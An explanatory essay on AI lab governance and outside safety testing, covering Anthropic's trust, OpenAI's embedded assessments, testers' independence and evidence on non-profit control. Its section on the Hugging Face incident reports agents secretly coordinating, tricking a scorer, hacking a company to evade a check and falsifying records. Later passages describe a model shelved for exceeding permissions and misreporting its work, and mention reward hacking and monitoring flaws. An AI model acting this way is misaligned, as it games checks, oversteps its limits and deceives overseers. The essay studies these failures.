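The founders control the general shareholder vote, which elects three of Anthropic's seven directors, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, the company's president. The trust alone elects three more. It also nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee must consent to that director's appointment or removal, and Boston 25 News expects the founders to control the committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to choose a company's board nominees, but it exempts companies in which one group holds most of the votes, including Anthropic.

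The trust therefore fills a majority of seats, but it and the founders can each fill only three on their own. The seventh director has to be acceptable to both.

The trustees choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. When Anthropic filed its final prospectus, four of the five seats were filled. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation, chairs the trust. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist.

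The trustees are experienced people with reputations independent of Anthropic, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Trustees who cannot judge the evidence about a model themselves must rely on somebody else's judgement, and the people who know most about Anthropic's models work for Anthropic.

### Who can overrule the trust

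Before the offering, a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust, as Fortune (2026) reported in June. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found no such power in the company's certificate of incorporation and concluded that it must be in the trust's own agreement. That agreement is not public, even though the trust was the company's most important safeguard.

Mowshowitz reads the October filing to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' votes come from their Class E shares, which depend almost entirely on how much of their Anthropic stock they have pledged to charity.

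This seems better than leaving the decision to investors, because someone who has pledged a fortune to charity probably cares about more than getting rich. But charities receive more if the share price rises, so a generous employee has the same conflict of interest as the OpenAI Foundation, and she also works for the founders. The trust could easily lose a contest like the one at OpenAI in 2023, when staff overwhelmingly supported their chief executive against the board even though much less money was at stake.

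### If the trust wanted a delay and the founders did not

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model that is very good at hacking. The trustees want three more months of work on its safeguards, and the founders want to release it now.

The trustees cannot order a delay, because their share carries no vote on such decisions. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that they cannot dismiss the chief executive directly either. They have to work through the directors, who don't have to follow their instructions. Even a director the trust elected must weigh the shareholders' interests along with other interests.

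If the dispute reaches the board, the three directors elected by the general vote might side with the founders, while the three elected by the trust alone might want to wait.

| Seventh director | Votes for and against delay | What the losing side can do |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to wait | 4–3 | The founders can ask employees to help them overrule the trust |
| Wants to release | 3–4 | The trust needs the nominating committee's consent to replace the director |
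| Seat is empty | 3–3 | The result depends on the rule for breaking ties |

The last case is realistic, because the trust had an empty seat on the board in early October. According to loops, the chief executive could break a tie at that time. If that rule still applied, Amodei could release the model. Even without it, a tie might favour release, because managers can usually go ahead unless the board stops them.

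The trust could replace any of its own three directors who voted against the delay, but this would secure only three of the four votes it needs. Gadinis makes the same point about a wider conflict, warning that the trustees "may not be able to remove a majority" of the board.

If the trust did win by four votes to three, the founders could not use their 50.1% to remove the directors responsible, because the Class F share has no vote on the trust's seats. Their strongest leverage might be the threat to resign in protest, since the lab could then lose much of its staff, and the directors would know this when they voted. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, cites OpenAI as a reason not to assume that an AI company's documents show who really holds power.

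OpenAI's committee has more direct power than Anthropic's trustees, because it can halt a release without winning a vote on the company's board. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on that board, while Anthropic's trustees are a separate body and gain nothing from a higher share price. Giving people like Anthropic's trustees the power to halt a release would be a stronger design than either.

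### The promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a promise to pause that had been part of its 2023 safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Jared Kaplan's reason, that one company's promise made little sense while its rivals raced ahead, is somewhat persuasive. If a careful lab stops and careless ones continue, the most capable models will come from the careless labs, and the pause may have made the world less safe. In the race model, too, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows.

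Critics such as Tech Trenches think that Anthropic gives up its promises when they become hard to keep. The timing supports this view, since a promise to pause matters most when rivals are close and stopping would hurt the company. A company that pauses only when it is well ahead keeps only the easier part of that promise.

Anthropic may sincerely believe that pausing alone would do harm, and may also find that belief convenient. Outsiders could tell whether the belief was sincere or merely convenient if Anthropic had said in advance how large a lead would be enough for it to pause, or what evidence about its rivals would change its mind.

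Anthropic's decision to drop the promise is weak evidence against the trust, because trust-appointed directors did not yet have a majority on the board. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, quotes an announcement of 14 April 2026 that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan had given them one. That was about two months after Anthropic dropped the promise. A similar change today would be a better test of the trust, particularly if the directors it appointed opposed the change.

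PBC law was not an obstacle in February either. A shareholder who sued would have had to argue that the directors had failed to balance the three interests, and the directors could have answered that falling behind reckless rivals would harm the public as well as investors.

### Freedom for managers or a restraint on them

Defenders of the structure can point to decisions that may have cost Anthropic money. The company limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. According to the filing, it also chose not to develop "commercially attractive" image and video generation products, so that it could use its computers for research and safety. Anthropic warned investors that its governance could lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests.

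These examples show managers acting for reasons other than immediate profit. An ordinary company's managers can do that too, though they have more to fear from shareholders. The examples don't show that the structure forced managers to do anything. Anthropic's leaders wanted to limit Mythos Preview, and there is no known case of the trust or its directors forcing them to hold back a model they wanted to release. Some of the decisions may also have been good business, since a lab short of chips has to leave some products to others.

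Founder control has no particular connection with safety. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 American technology companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of share. These structures can also protect managers from shareholders who want more caution. Meta, which Mark Zuckerberg controls through special shares, agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over concerns about children's safety. According to The Straits Times, the company had spent years resisting shareholders who tried to raise the issue at its annual meetings.

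The founders' share makes Anthropic about as careful as its founders want it to be. That could be an advantage if they are more careful than the investors who would otherwise control the company. But the founders' share offers no protection if they are wrong about a danger, or if years of competition change what they are willing to risk. Only the trust was designed to handle those cases, and it can't do so without the seventh director's vote.

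According to the argument against profit, managers can tell themselves that investors leave them no choice. Anthropic's structure makes this hard for its founders to claim, because they control most of the shareholders' votes and the law lets directors put safety ahead of returns. They can still blame competitors, as Kaplan did in February, and no arrangement of shares within one company can remove that excuse.

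The trust will become stronger when the Class F share ends, because the employees' Class E shares will end with it. Mowshowitz expects this to happen well after the period when Anthropic thinks AI will transform the world. Until then, the people whose decisions the trustees are supposed to check are also best placed to overrule the trustees.

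## Safety organisations that sell no AI models

Anthropic's trustees depend mostly on the company's own staff to tell them whether a model is dangerous. An outside tester that sells no models could give them a second opinion without being under pressure to meet a launch date. But because it has no launch of its own to postpone, it makes AI safer only if it changes what someone else does, usually a commercial lab.

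A tester has to get access to a model or its records, find a fault, tell people who can act on it, and get them to act. If each step had a 70% chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded (an invented figure), the tester would change a decision in about 24% of cases. A tester that never missed a fault would raise this only to about 34%, because the lab could still refuse access, restrict the report or ignore it.

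### METR and the Hugging Face attack

METR is an American non-profit that measures what AI models can do on their own and how they might escape human control. Donors fund its work, and in 2024 it received $17 million through the Audacious Project, which pools money from philanthropists. It takes no payment from labs for its assessments but accepts free use of their models.

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, work at its offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found in more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning.

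OpenAI had given the agents hacking tasks, some of which were impossible by mistake. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to leave each other messages, and many worked together to trick the automated scorer. The roughly 700 that attacked Hugging Face did so mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They believed it would check whether they had obtained their answers honestly, and they broke into the company to get around that check. The investigators believe OpenAI had never built such a check.

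The agents had made small falsifications in about 7% of the records that the investigators evaluated. This matters beyond the one incident because labs rely on such records to notice when a model misbehaves.

OpenAI first planned a two-day visit. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI gave them more data and invited them back twice. The three investigators still had only six days on site, or at most 18 working days between them, so they left much of the reading to AI agents. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) quotes one investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, as saying that these agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Mother Jones's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the investigators describe the problem almost as frankly in their own report.

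OpenAI drew on the investigation for its own report, but it is hard to say how much METR contributed to the extra isolation and monitoring OpenAI promised. OpenAI had strong reasons to tighten its tests anyway, and its planned fixes were outside the investigators' remit. More clearly, the investigation gave the public a detailed account of the agents' behaviour from people OpenAI did not employ.

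METR has since called for deeper investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants outsiders to be able to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's countermeasures would work. It expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

### A tester inside the government

The UK AI Security Institute does similar work as part of the British government, which set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. As of 2025, it received about £66 million a year from taxpayers, so it doesn't need donors or customers. But it has no legal power to demand access to models and relies on agreements with the labs.

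OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the institute had tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The institute's testers could use versions of the models that do not refuse harmful requests, and could read the reasoning of the systems that monitor the models. They sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses. OpenAI said that some of these led to technical fixes, and others to stricter enforcement or better training for its filters.

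In this case a public body completed all four steps. However, the account of the response comes from OpenAI, and repairing a filter is much easier for a lab than holding back a model. The case shows that labs act on findings when doing so is fairly easy.

### Where the lab can stop a finding

METR can evaluate some models without the developer's permission. Its page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists six recent evaluations. Five were partnerships with OpenAI or Anthropic, and the sixth covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, with no company involvement. This was possible because the developers had published those models for anyone to download. Most leading American models, by contrast, run only on computers that the lab controls.

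The table compares OpenAI's influence over the Hugging Face investigation with its influence over a programme that it announced in November 2026.

| Step | Hugging Face investigation | November programme |
|---|---|---|
| Access | OpenAI set the dates to examine and supplied the data | OpenAI agrees the scope with each assessor |
| Finding | Three outsiders had six days on site | Pilots run for weeks or months, but OpenAI limits whom some assessors may interview |
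| Publication | OpenAI could remove anything not already public | OpenAI can ask for redactions |
| Response | OpenAI's fixes were outside the scope | OpenAI decides what to change |

A tester can also limit its own criticism. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they worried about discouraging labs from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls as they drafted the report and negotiated redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. METR likewise said in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that it had left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. Leaving out weak claims may be good practice, but readers cannot tell whether METR would also have left out flattering claims that were equally weak.

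This pressure comes from METR's need for further invitations to do its job, not from profit, since METR has no owners and took no fee from OpenAI.

Companies sometimes respond to findings that haven't been published. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, by Soni and Mehraj, says that METR and Redwood reported flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system after a separate pilot. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the testers had not verified the fixes and had agreed to publish only a summary. A private report can therefore make a system safer, but it helps regulators and rival labs less than a published one would, and the public has to trust the company's word.

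The clearest account of outside advice changing a lab's methods concerns gpt-oss, two models that OpenAI released in 2025 for anyone to download. OpenAI's staff tried to retrain the models to help with biological or computer attacks, to find out whether a criminal could do the same, and OpenAI asked outsiders to review the experiment. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that the reviewers' comments changed the final experiment, and that OpenAI published which suggestions it had adopted and why it had rejected others. The reviewers therefore changed the evidence behind the release, but OpenAI did not claim that they changed its decision to release the models.

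### OpenAI's embedded assessments

In September 2026 Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations. Embedded assessors work inside a lab instead of testing a nearly finished model from outside. This may let them see problems that appear during training or while the lab's own staff use a model, as happened before the attack on Hugging Face.

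Transluce, an American non-profit, has published unusually full terms for its assessment pilot with OpenAI. For six weeks from early December, its staff will have access to a handful of models, some of OpenAI's safety tests and many records of earlier runs. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) states that this is not comparable to employee-level access. Transluce promises to report what its staff requested, what OpenAI refused and how that affected their conclusions.

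Disputes go first to Transluce's contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also complain to the committee directly and will give it the complete, unredacted findings. Those findings could help the committee, which has no known staff of its own, but a complaint to the committee is still an appeal within OpenAI's structure.

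Limits on interviews may matter as much as limits on data. Apollo Research, another of the assessors, can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if another employee approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

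Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo over lunch that her team ignored a warning. Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. This rule protects OpenAI from gossip, but it also makes a true account hard to publish when the only evidence is a conversation.

Employees may also be cautious because OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, including its technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the stated reason was that they had inappropriately shared information with outside safety partners, and fears that the dismissals will discourage others from talking. Outsiders cannot tell whether the dismissals were justified. All three consider the new programme a retreat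 from Altman's promise.

Apollo and Transluce control their own reports, within limits. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how a redaction weakens its case. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap because an internal model took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

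OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. A delay is sensible for a security flaw, because publishing it early would help attackers, but it mainly helps OpenAI if the finding is that the company has neglected its own rules.

These terms are better than some earlier ones. OpenAI's 2025 contracts required assessors to get its written approval before publishing anything. As recently as June 2026, METR (2026) said in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post. By November, Apollo had won the right to publish unfavourable conclusions and to explain what it could not examine. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI linked the programme to the independent assessments it had promised in the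 White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that several AI companies signed in September.

But none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which Mowshowitz considers the main job of an embedded evaluator. METR may choose what to look for within OpenAI's largest training run of its kind, but OpenAI admits that this is narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed.

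### Non-profit status and independence

The four assessors are different kinds of organisation.

| Assessor | Organisation | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Non-profit | Misbehaviour in a large training run |
| Transluce | Non-profit | The quality of OpenAI's own safety tests |
| Apollo Research | Research group that also offers monitoring software | Whether models secretly work against their developers |
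| Goodfire | Company with private investors | What happens inside models during training |

Goodfire looks the least independent. It specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. OpenAI says its own researchers are the main audience for Goodfire's findings, which Mowshowitz thinks resembles contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, invested in Goodfire in 2025.

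An owner who might one day sell a company to OpenAI has a reason not to embarrass OpenAI. Nobody at METR or Transluce has that reason, because both are non-profits, and the non-distribution constraint would stop anyone from keeping the proceeds of a sale.

Selling no AI models does not remove the more ordinary conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises a checklist that testers use to show their independence. The checklist covers evaluators who work for the lab during the evaluation, but not those who have a job offer from it or have just left a job there. When METR assessed Anthropic before its share sale, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job, yet the checklist still showed that nobody was working for both organisations. METR disclosed the talks on the same page, but a stricter rule would have taken the evaluator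 off the project.

A non-profit salary can make this conflict worse. Suppose an evaluator earns $200,000 at a charity and a lab might offer her $800,000, much of it in shares. The prospect of that job could influence her even if the lab pays the charity nothing. Scientific journals often ask authors about recent ties as well as current ones, and PNAS asks about the previous 48 months. OpenAI's rules for its assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. OpenAI can also screen Transluce's staff for conflicts before they start, so the company under assessment decides which conflicts matter.

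The testers define independence by an assessor's ties to AI labs rather than by its legal form. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks that frontier labs neither own nor govern an assessor, that they have no other significant business with it, and that no payment depend on the findings. These conditions could admit a company and exclude a charity that sells the lab another significant service. The forum is not neutral, since Transluce founded and chairs it.

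The terms of the November pilots do not clearly favour non-profits or commercial firms, and seem to have depended on what each assessor could negotiate. Transluce accepted a ban on publishing results about internal models even though it is a non-profit.

Independence also matters more for some tasks than for others. If Goodfire finds the part of a training run that teaches a model to cheat, OpenAI's engineers can use the discovery regardless of who owns Goodfire, and close cooperation might even help. But if the public wants to know whether OpenAI is telling the truth about its safeguards, a tester that hopes to win more business from OpenAI is not a reliable source. Being a non-profit makes a tester more credible only if the lab has no other way to influence it.

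### Developers without shareholders

Some non-profit and public organisations build their own models, so they do not need to ask for access. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero, a Canadian non-profit, in 2025 with about $30 million from donors. He wants to build what he calls a Scientist AI, which would have no goals of its own and would estimate how likely statements are to be true.

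Such a system could guard other developers' agents. Suppose an agent proposes to delete a company's backup files. If the guard estimates a 3% chance of serious harm and the limit is 1%, it blocks the action. The guard would have to assess the agent's plans accurately, and the agent's developer would have to agree to use it. LawZero started with a research programme rather than a competing chatbot, and no frontier lab appears to have adopted its method.

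Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, in 2014. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia promised it $152 million. The institute publishes its Olmo language models with their training data and code. The largest version of Olmo 3, from November 2025, has 32 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training.

Apertus, the Swiss public model, came out in September 2025. Two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built it with the national supercomputing centre. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb multiplies these two numbers by six to estimate the computing work:

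6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that training GPT-4 took roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Training Apertus took about a third of that, and it was released two and a half years after OpenAI released GPT-4. Computing work is only a rough guide to how far a model is from the frontier, because improved methods can produce a more capable model with the same amount of it.

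Anyone can do work on these open models that METR needs a lab's permission to do. A researcher who wants to know why Olmo flatters its users can search the training data for examples of flattery and train a version without them. But a small model may not have the problems that matter most. It probably can't organise hundreds of copies of itself to attack a company, so studying it may reveal little about agents that can.

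It is also hard to trace what the labs learn from open research, because a lab can use a paper's method without telling anyone. The public record contains no clear case of a frontier lab changing a major safety decision because of these developers, but this does not prove that they have had no influence.

### The donors and their ties to the labs

Most safety charities rely on gifts from people who made their fortunes in technology, and some of those donors have also invested in AI labs. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, invested in Anthropic in 2021. Moskovitz is also the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was still a charity. Tallinn and Open Philanthropy were among LawZero's first funders.

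Bak-Coleman's first post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), finds similar links among the 12 members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Many of them grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how gifts and careers can do the most good. Staff also move between these organisations and the labs. For example, the chief executive of Guidelight advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and later worked at a philanthropic fund. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the UN acknowledged conflicts after a related complaint about one of its AI panels.

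A donor who holds shares in an AI lab has the same conflict of interest as the OpenAI Foundation, because a damaging report could lower the shares' value. Such a tie does not prove that the donor has softened any report. Someone who worried about AI early might have invested in a lab that promised caution and also paid for outsiders to test it. Readers could judge the risk of bias more easily if charities listed their donors' large holdings in the labs they test.

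Donors can also shape the work by choosing which questions to fund, even if they never change a finding. If most donors fear that AI will escape human control, researchers who test for that danger will find funding more easily than those who study fraud or chatbots' effects on teenagers. Bak-Coleman thinks that warnings of human extinction are crank claims, so he objects to the donors' priorities as well as the conflicts of interest. Defenders can answer that customers already complain to companies about everyday faults, and that charity should pay for work on dangers nobody else covers. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the donors have judged those dangers correctly.

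Government funding only partly solves the problem of depending on philanthropists. The UK institute can test models without having to please a donor, but ministers also want AI companies to invest in Britain, and a new government could cut the institute's budget. Having several kinds of funder is probably safer than relying only on the one with the fewest conflicts of interest.

### Small budgets and borrowed credibility

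These sums are tiny compared with the labs' spending. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent an average of about $49 million a day on computing. METR's $17 million grant would cover a little over eight hours of that spending, and the UK institute's annual budget about two days.

However, limited access sometimes holds testers back more than lack of money. METR used about $400,000 of free computing in the Hugging Face investigation, but its main shortages were time on site and complete records. Apollo's six people will spend four months at OpenAI, or roughly 500 working days in total, compared with 18 for the summer investigation. A larger budget would help testers hire and keep such people, but they would still need OpenAI's permission to work there.

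A more serious criticism is that outside testing may do more for a lab's reputation than for safety. After METR's investigation, a commenter responding to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. If customers and politicians hear only that independent experts have checked the models, a narrow test could make them less worried than they ought to be and weaken support for a law requiring labs to be more open.

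Testers reply that refusing to take part would leave the public with only the company's version. They also publish the limits of their access so readers can give the results less weight. This helps readers who study the report, and Transluce's blunt statement about its access made it easier for journalists to challenge OpenAI's claims. Publishing the limits helps less when a company quotes the favourable conclusion in an advertisement and leaves them out.

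A tester could respond more strongly by refusing terms that are too narrow and explaining why. METR can do that more easily than a business that needs the contract, because its donors would still pay its staff. But METR would then know less about OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could invite a less demanding tester.

The commenter wanted labs to give investigators the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after an American plane crash, and suggested requiring it by law after serious incidents. The board can investigate without the airline's permission. An AI investigator with similar powers could publish an unflattering report without worrying that labs would stop inviting outsiders in, a concern METR had in August.

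## What evidence would show that non-profit status changes outcomes

The dispute about non-profits depends on comparing how an AI lab behaved with how it would have behaved under a different owner. An investigator with the power to enter the lab could find out what went wrong there, but could not observe the alternative.

### One lab, two possible owners

Imagine scoring how carefully a lab makes its safety decisions, from 0 to 100. Let Y(charity) be its score if a charity controls it, and Y(shareholders) its score if ordinary shareholders do, with the same staff, models and rivals. The effect of charitable control on that lab is

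effect = Y(charity) − Y(shareholders)

Nobody can observe the same lab's safety score as both a non-profit and a commercial firm at the same time, so researchers have to estimate the missing score from other labs or from the same lab at another time. Those labs or periods may differ in more than ownership.

Control and legal form can also change separately. If OpenAI's charity gave up its right to appoint directors, the company would still be a PBC, but investors could choose who ran it. If Anthropic became a non-profit and kept its directors, nobody could take out the profits, but control would stay the same. A study that mixes the two kinds of change cannot show which one affected outcomes.

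A lab that lost its investors would probably have fewer chips, and might build less dangerous models for that reason alone. A researcher who wants to know whether profit distorts people's judgement should therefore compare labs with equal budgets. But a regulator deciding whether to let a charity become a for-profit company should count the effect of the extra money that conversion would bring.

### Why comparing labs can mislead

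People who worry about AI are more likely to choose an unusual structure for their lab. Suppose worried founders add 20 points to a lab's safety score and charitable control adds 5. If only worried founders choose charitable control, and other labs score 40, the charity-controlled labs will score 65. Of that 25-point gap, 20 points are a selection effect.

Anthropic could eventually provide a better test. Its trust will gain power once enough founders have left, so outsiders could see whether the structure still makes the company cautious without the people who designed it.

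Labs also copy each other, which can hide a real effect. Suppose a charity-controlled lab adopts a policy that raises its score from 50 to 70, and its rivals copy enough of it to rise from 50 to 60. Comparing the labs afterwards would show a gap of only 10 points. If charitable control led to the policy, that gap would leave out half of the first lab's improvement and all of its rivals'.

Governments can also make labs look alike. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI at first released GPT-5.6 only to trusted partners because the US government asked it to. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, compare this with an earlier directive asking Anthropic to restrict two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A researcher who counted restricted releases as signs of caution would credit the companies with the government's decisions.

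The worst outcomes are too rare to compare directly, as the earlier example of ten labs showed. Researchers therefore have to study more frequent events, such as delays and small breaches, and hope that labs that handle these well will also avoid catastrophes.

### Two labs at the top of a list of seven

Suppose that two labs out of seven are mission-controlled, meaning that a charity or trust chooses at least some of their directors. An expert ranks all seven for safety, and those two come first and second. If control makes no difference and every order is equally likely, one of the two has a 2/7 chance of coming first, and the other then has a 1/6 chance of coming second:

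2/7 × 1/6 = 1/21

Luck alone would put the two mission-controlled labs first and second of the seven about 4.8% of the time. Researchers often take a result seriously when luck would produce it less than 5% of the time, so this one would just qualify. No ranking of these seven labs could provide stronger evidence, because two labs cannot do better than first and second. With six mission-controlled labs and six others, luck would give the first group all of the top six places only once in 924 times, but there are far fewer than six mission-controlled labs at the frontier.

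A supporter could also quote only the most favourable of several rankings. If three experts produced unrelated rankings, there would be a 14% chance that at least one of them put the two labs on top.

Even if both labs were much less likely to have come top by chance, that would rule out only luck as the explanation. Their founders' beliefs could have put them there even if their legal structures had no effect.

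### The AI Safety Index

The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is a real ranking close to this example. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. A panel of seven experts used this evidence to grade nine AI companies, deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The overall score is the average across the six areas, on a scale from 0 (an F) to 4 (an A).

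| Company | Overall score | Governance grade | Answered the institute's survey? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C− | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | No |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No |

The two mission-controlled companies came first and second. If the rankings were random, this would happen once in 36 times among all nine companies, but once in 10 times among the five American ones, which face more similar laws and rivals. OpenAI scored only 0.27 points above Google DeepMind, while scores among the seven companies without a charity or trust range from 0.33 to 2.01, so something other than mission control must explain most of the differences.

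The ranking is partly circular. One governance indicator is based on whether a company's legal structure contains enforceable commitments to put safety before profit, so a company can earn credit for its structure without evidence that the structure works. But the order at the top does not depend on the governance grade. If we average the other five letter grades, Anthropic gets about 2.5, OpenAI 2.1 and Google DeepMind 2.0.

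Openness may matter more. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh in the first edition for which it did not respond. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions, but experts may also give higher grades to companies they know more about. The Future of Life Institute relies mainly on public information and cannot check each company's claims. This is a serious limit because Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that frontier labs were disclosing less and that independent tests did not always confirm developers' results.

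The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so OpenAI's second place does not reflect its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July.

Testing the models directly avoids some of these problems. In December 2026 the start-up Gray Swan launched a tracker that applies 17 benchmarks to models from different labs. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to score well without really doing the task. Its rate was 0.8%, compared with 4.1% for two of Anthropic's models and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

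But a Google model did best at resisting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the AI reads. Attacks on Gemini 4 Argon succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time, and Anthropic's models were close behind. Supporters of either kind of company could pick a test that favours their side.

Gray Swan says it pays for these public evaluations itself and controls the findings. But its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, also chairs the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee. A tester without that connection should repeat the comparison before anyone uses it as evidence for OpenAI's structure.

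### Breaches, pauses and a shelved model

The table compares what four developers did in 2026. A dash means only that Not For Private Gain, CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* and the Future of Life Institute describe no such case, so it should not count as a "no".

| Developer | Who has control | Did its models break into outside systems? | Examples of holding back |
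|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A charity appoints the directors | Yes | Paused some training and shelved a model |
| Anthropic | Founders hold most votes and a trust elects some directors | Yes | Delayed training its next model by at least six weeks |
| Meta | Its founder, through special shares | Yes | – |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, an ordinary company | – | – |

Breaches happened under three different kinds of control. According to the Future of Life Institute, all four developers had also weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a voluntary system eroding before governments had replaced it.

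The best example of restraint in the table is OpenAI's decision in late September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told CBS News that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its permissions and telling users what it had done. *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek report on reporter.gr based on the Wall Street Journal's, adds that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing demanding tasks without help, and that OpenAI had planned to release it in October.

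An ordinary company might have done the same, because businesses do not want an agent that exceeds its permissions and misreports its work. Supporters of charitable control can attribute the decision to the directors' duty to ignore shareholders' losses in safety decisions, but Jain's account does not mention the charity's committee. Customers also waited only about seven weeks for OpenAI's replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* lists it among the new models available by the day Anthropic's shares began trading in November.

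### How far this record should move anyone

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that charitable control makes a lab noticeably more careful. She then learns three things about a charity-controlled lab. For each, she has to estimate how likely it would be if charitable control helped and how likely it would be if charitable control made no difference. The figures in this example are invented.

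| News about the lab | Chance if control helps | Chance if it makes no difference | Her belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its models break into another company | 70% | 80% | 47% |
| It weakens its pledge to pause | 80% | 90% | 44% |
| It shelves a new model | 30% | 20% | 54% |

In the first row, she starts with a 50% belief that control helps. Multiplying that by the 70% chance of a breach if control helps gives 35%. The same calculation if control doesn't help gives 50% × 80%, or 40%. Her updated belief that control helps is 35 ÷ (35 + 40), or about 47%, and she starts the next row from there.

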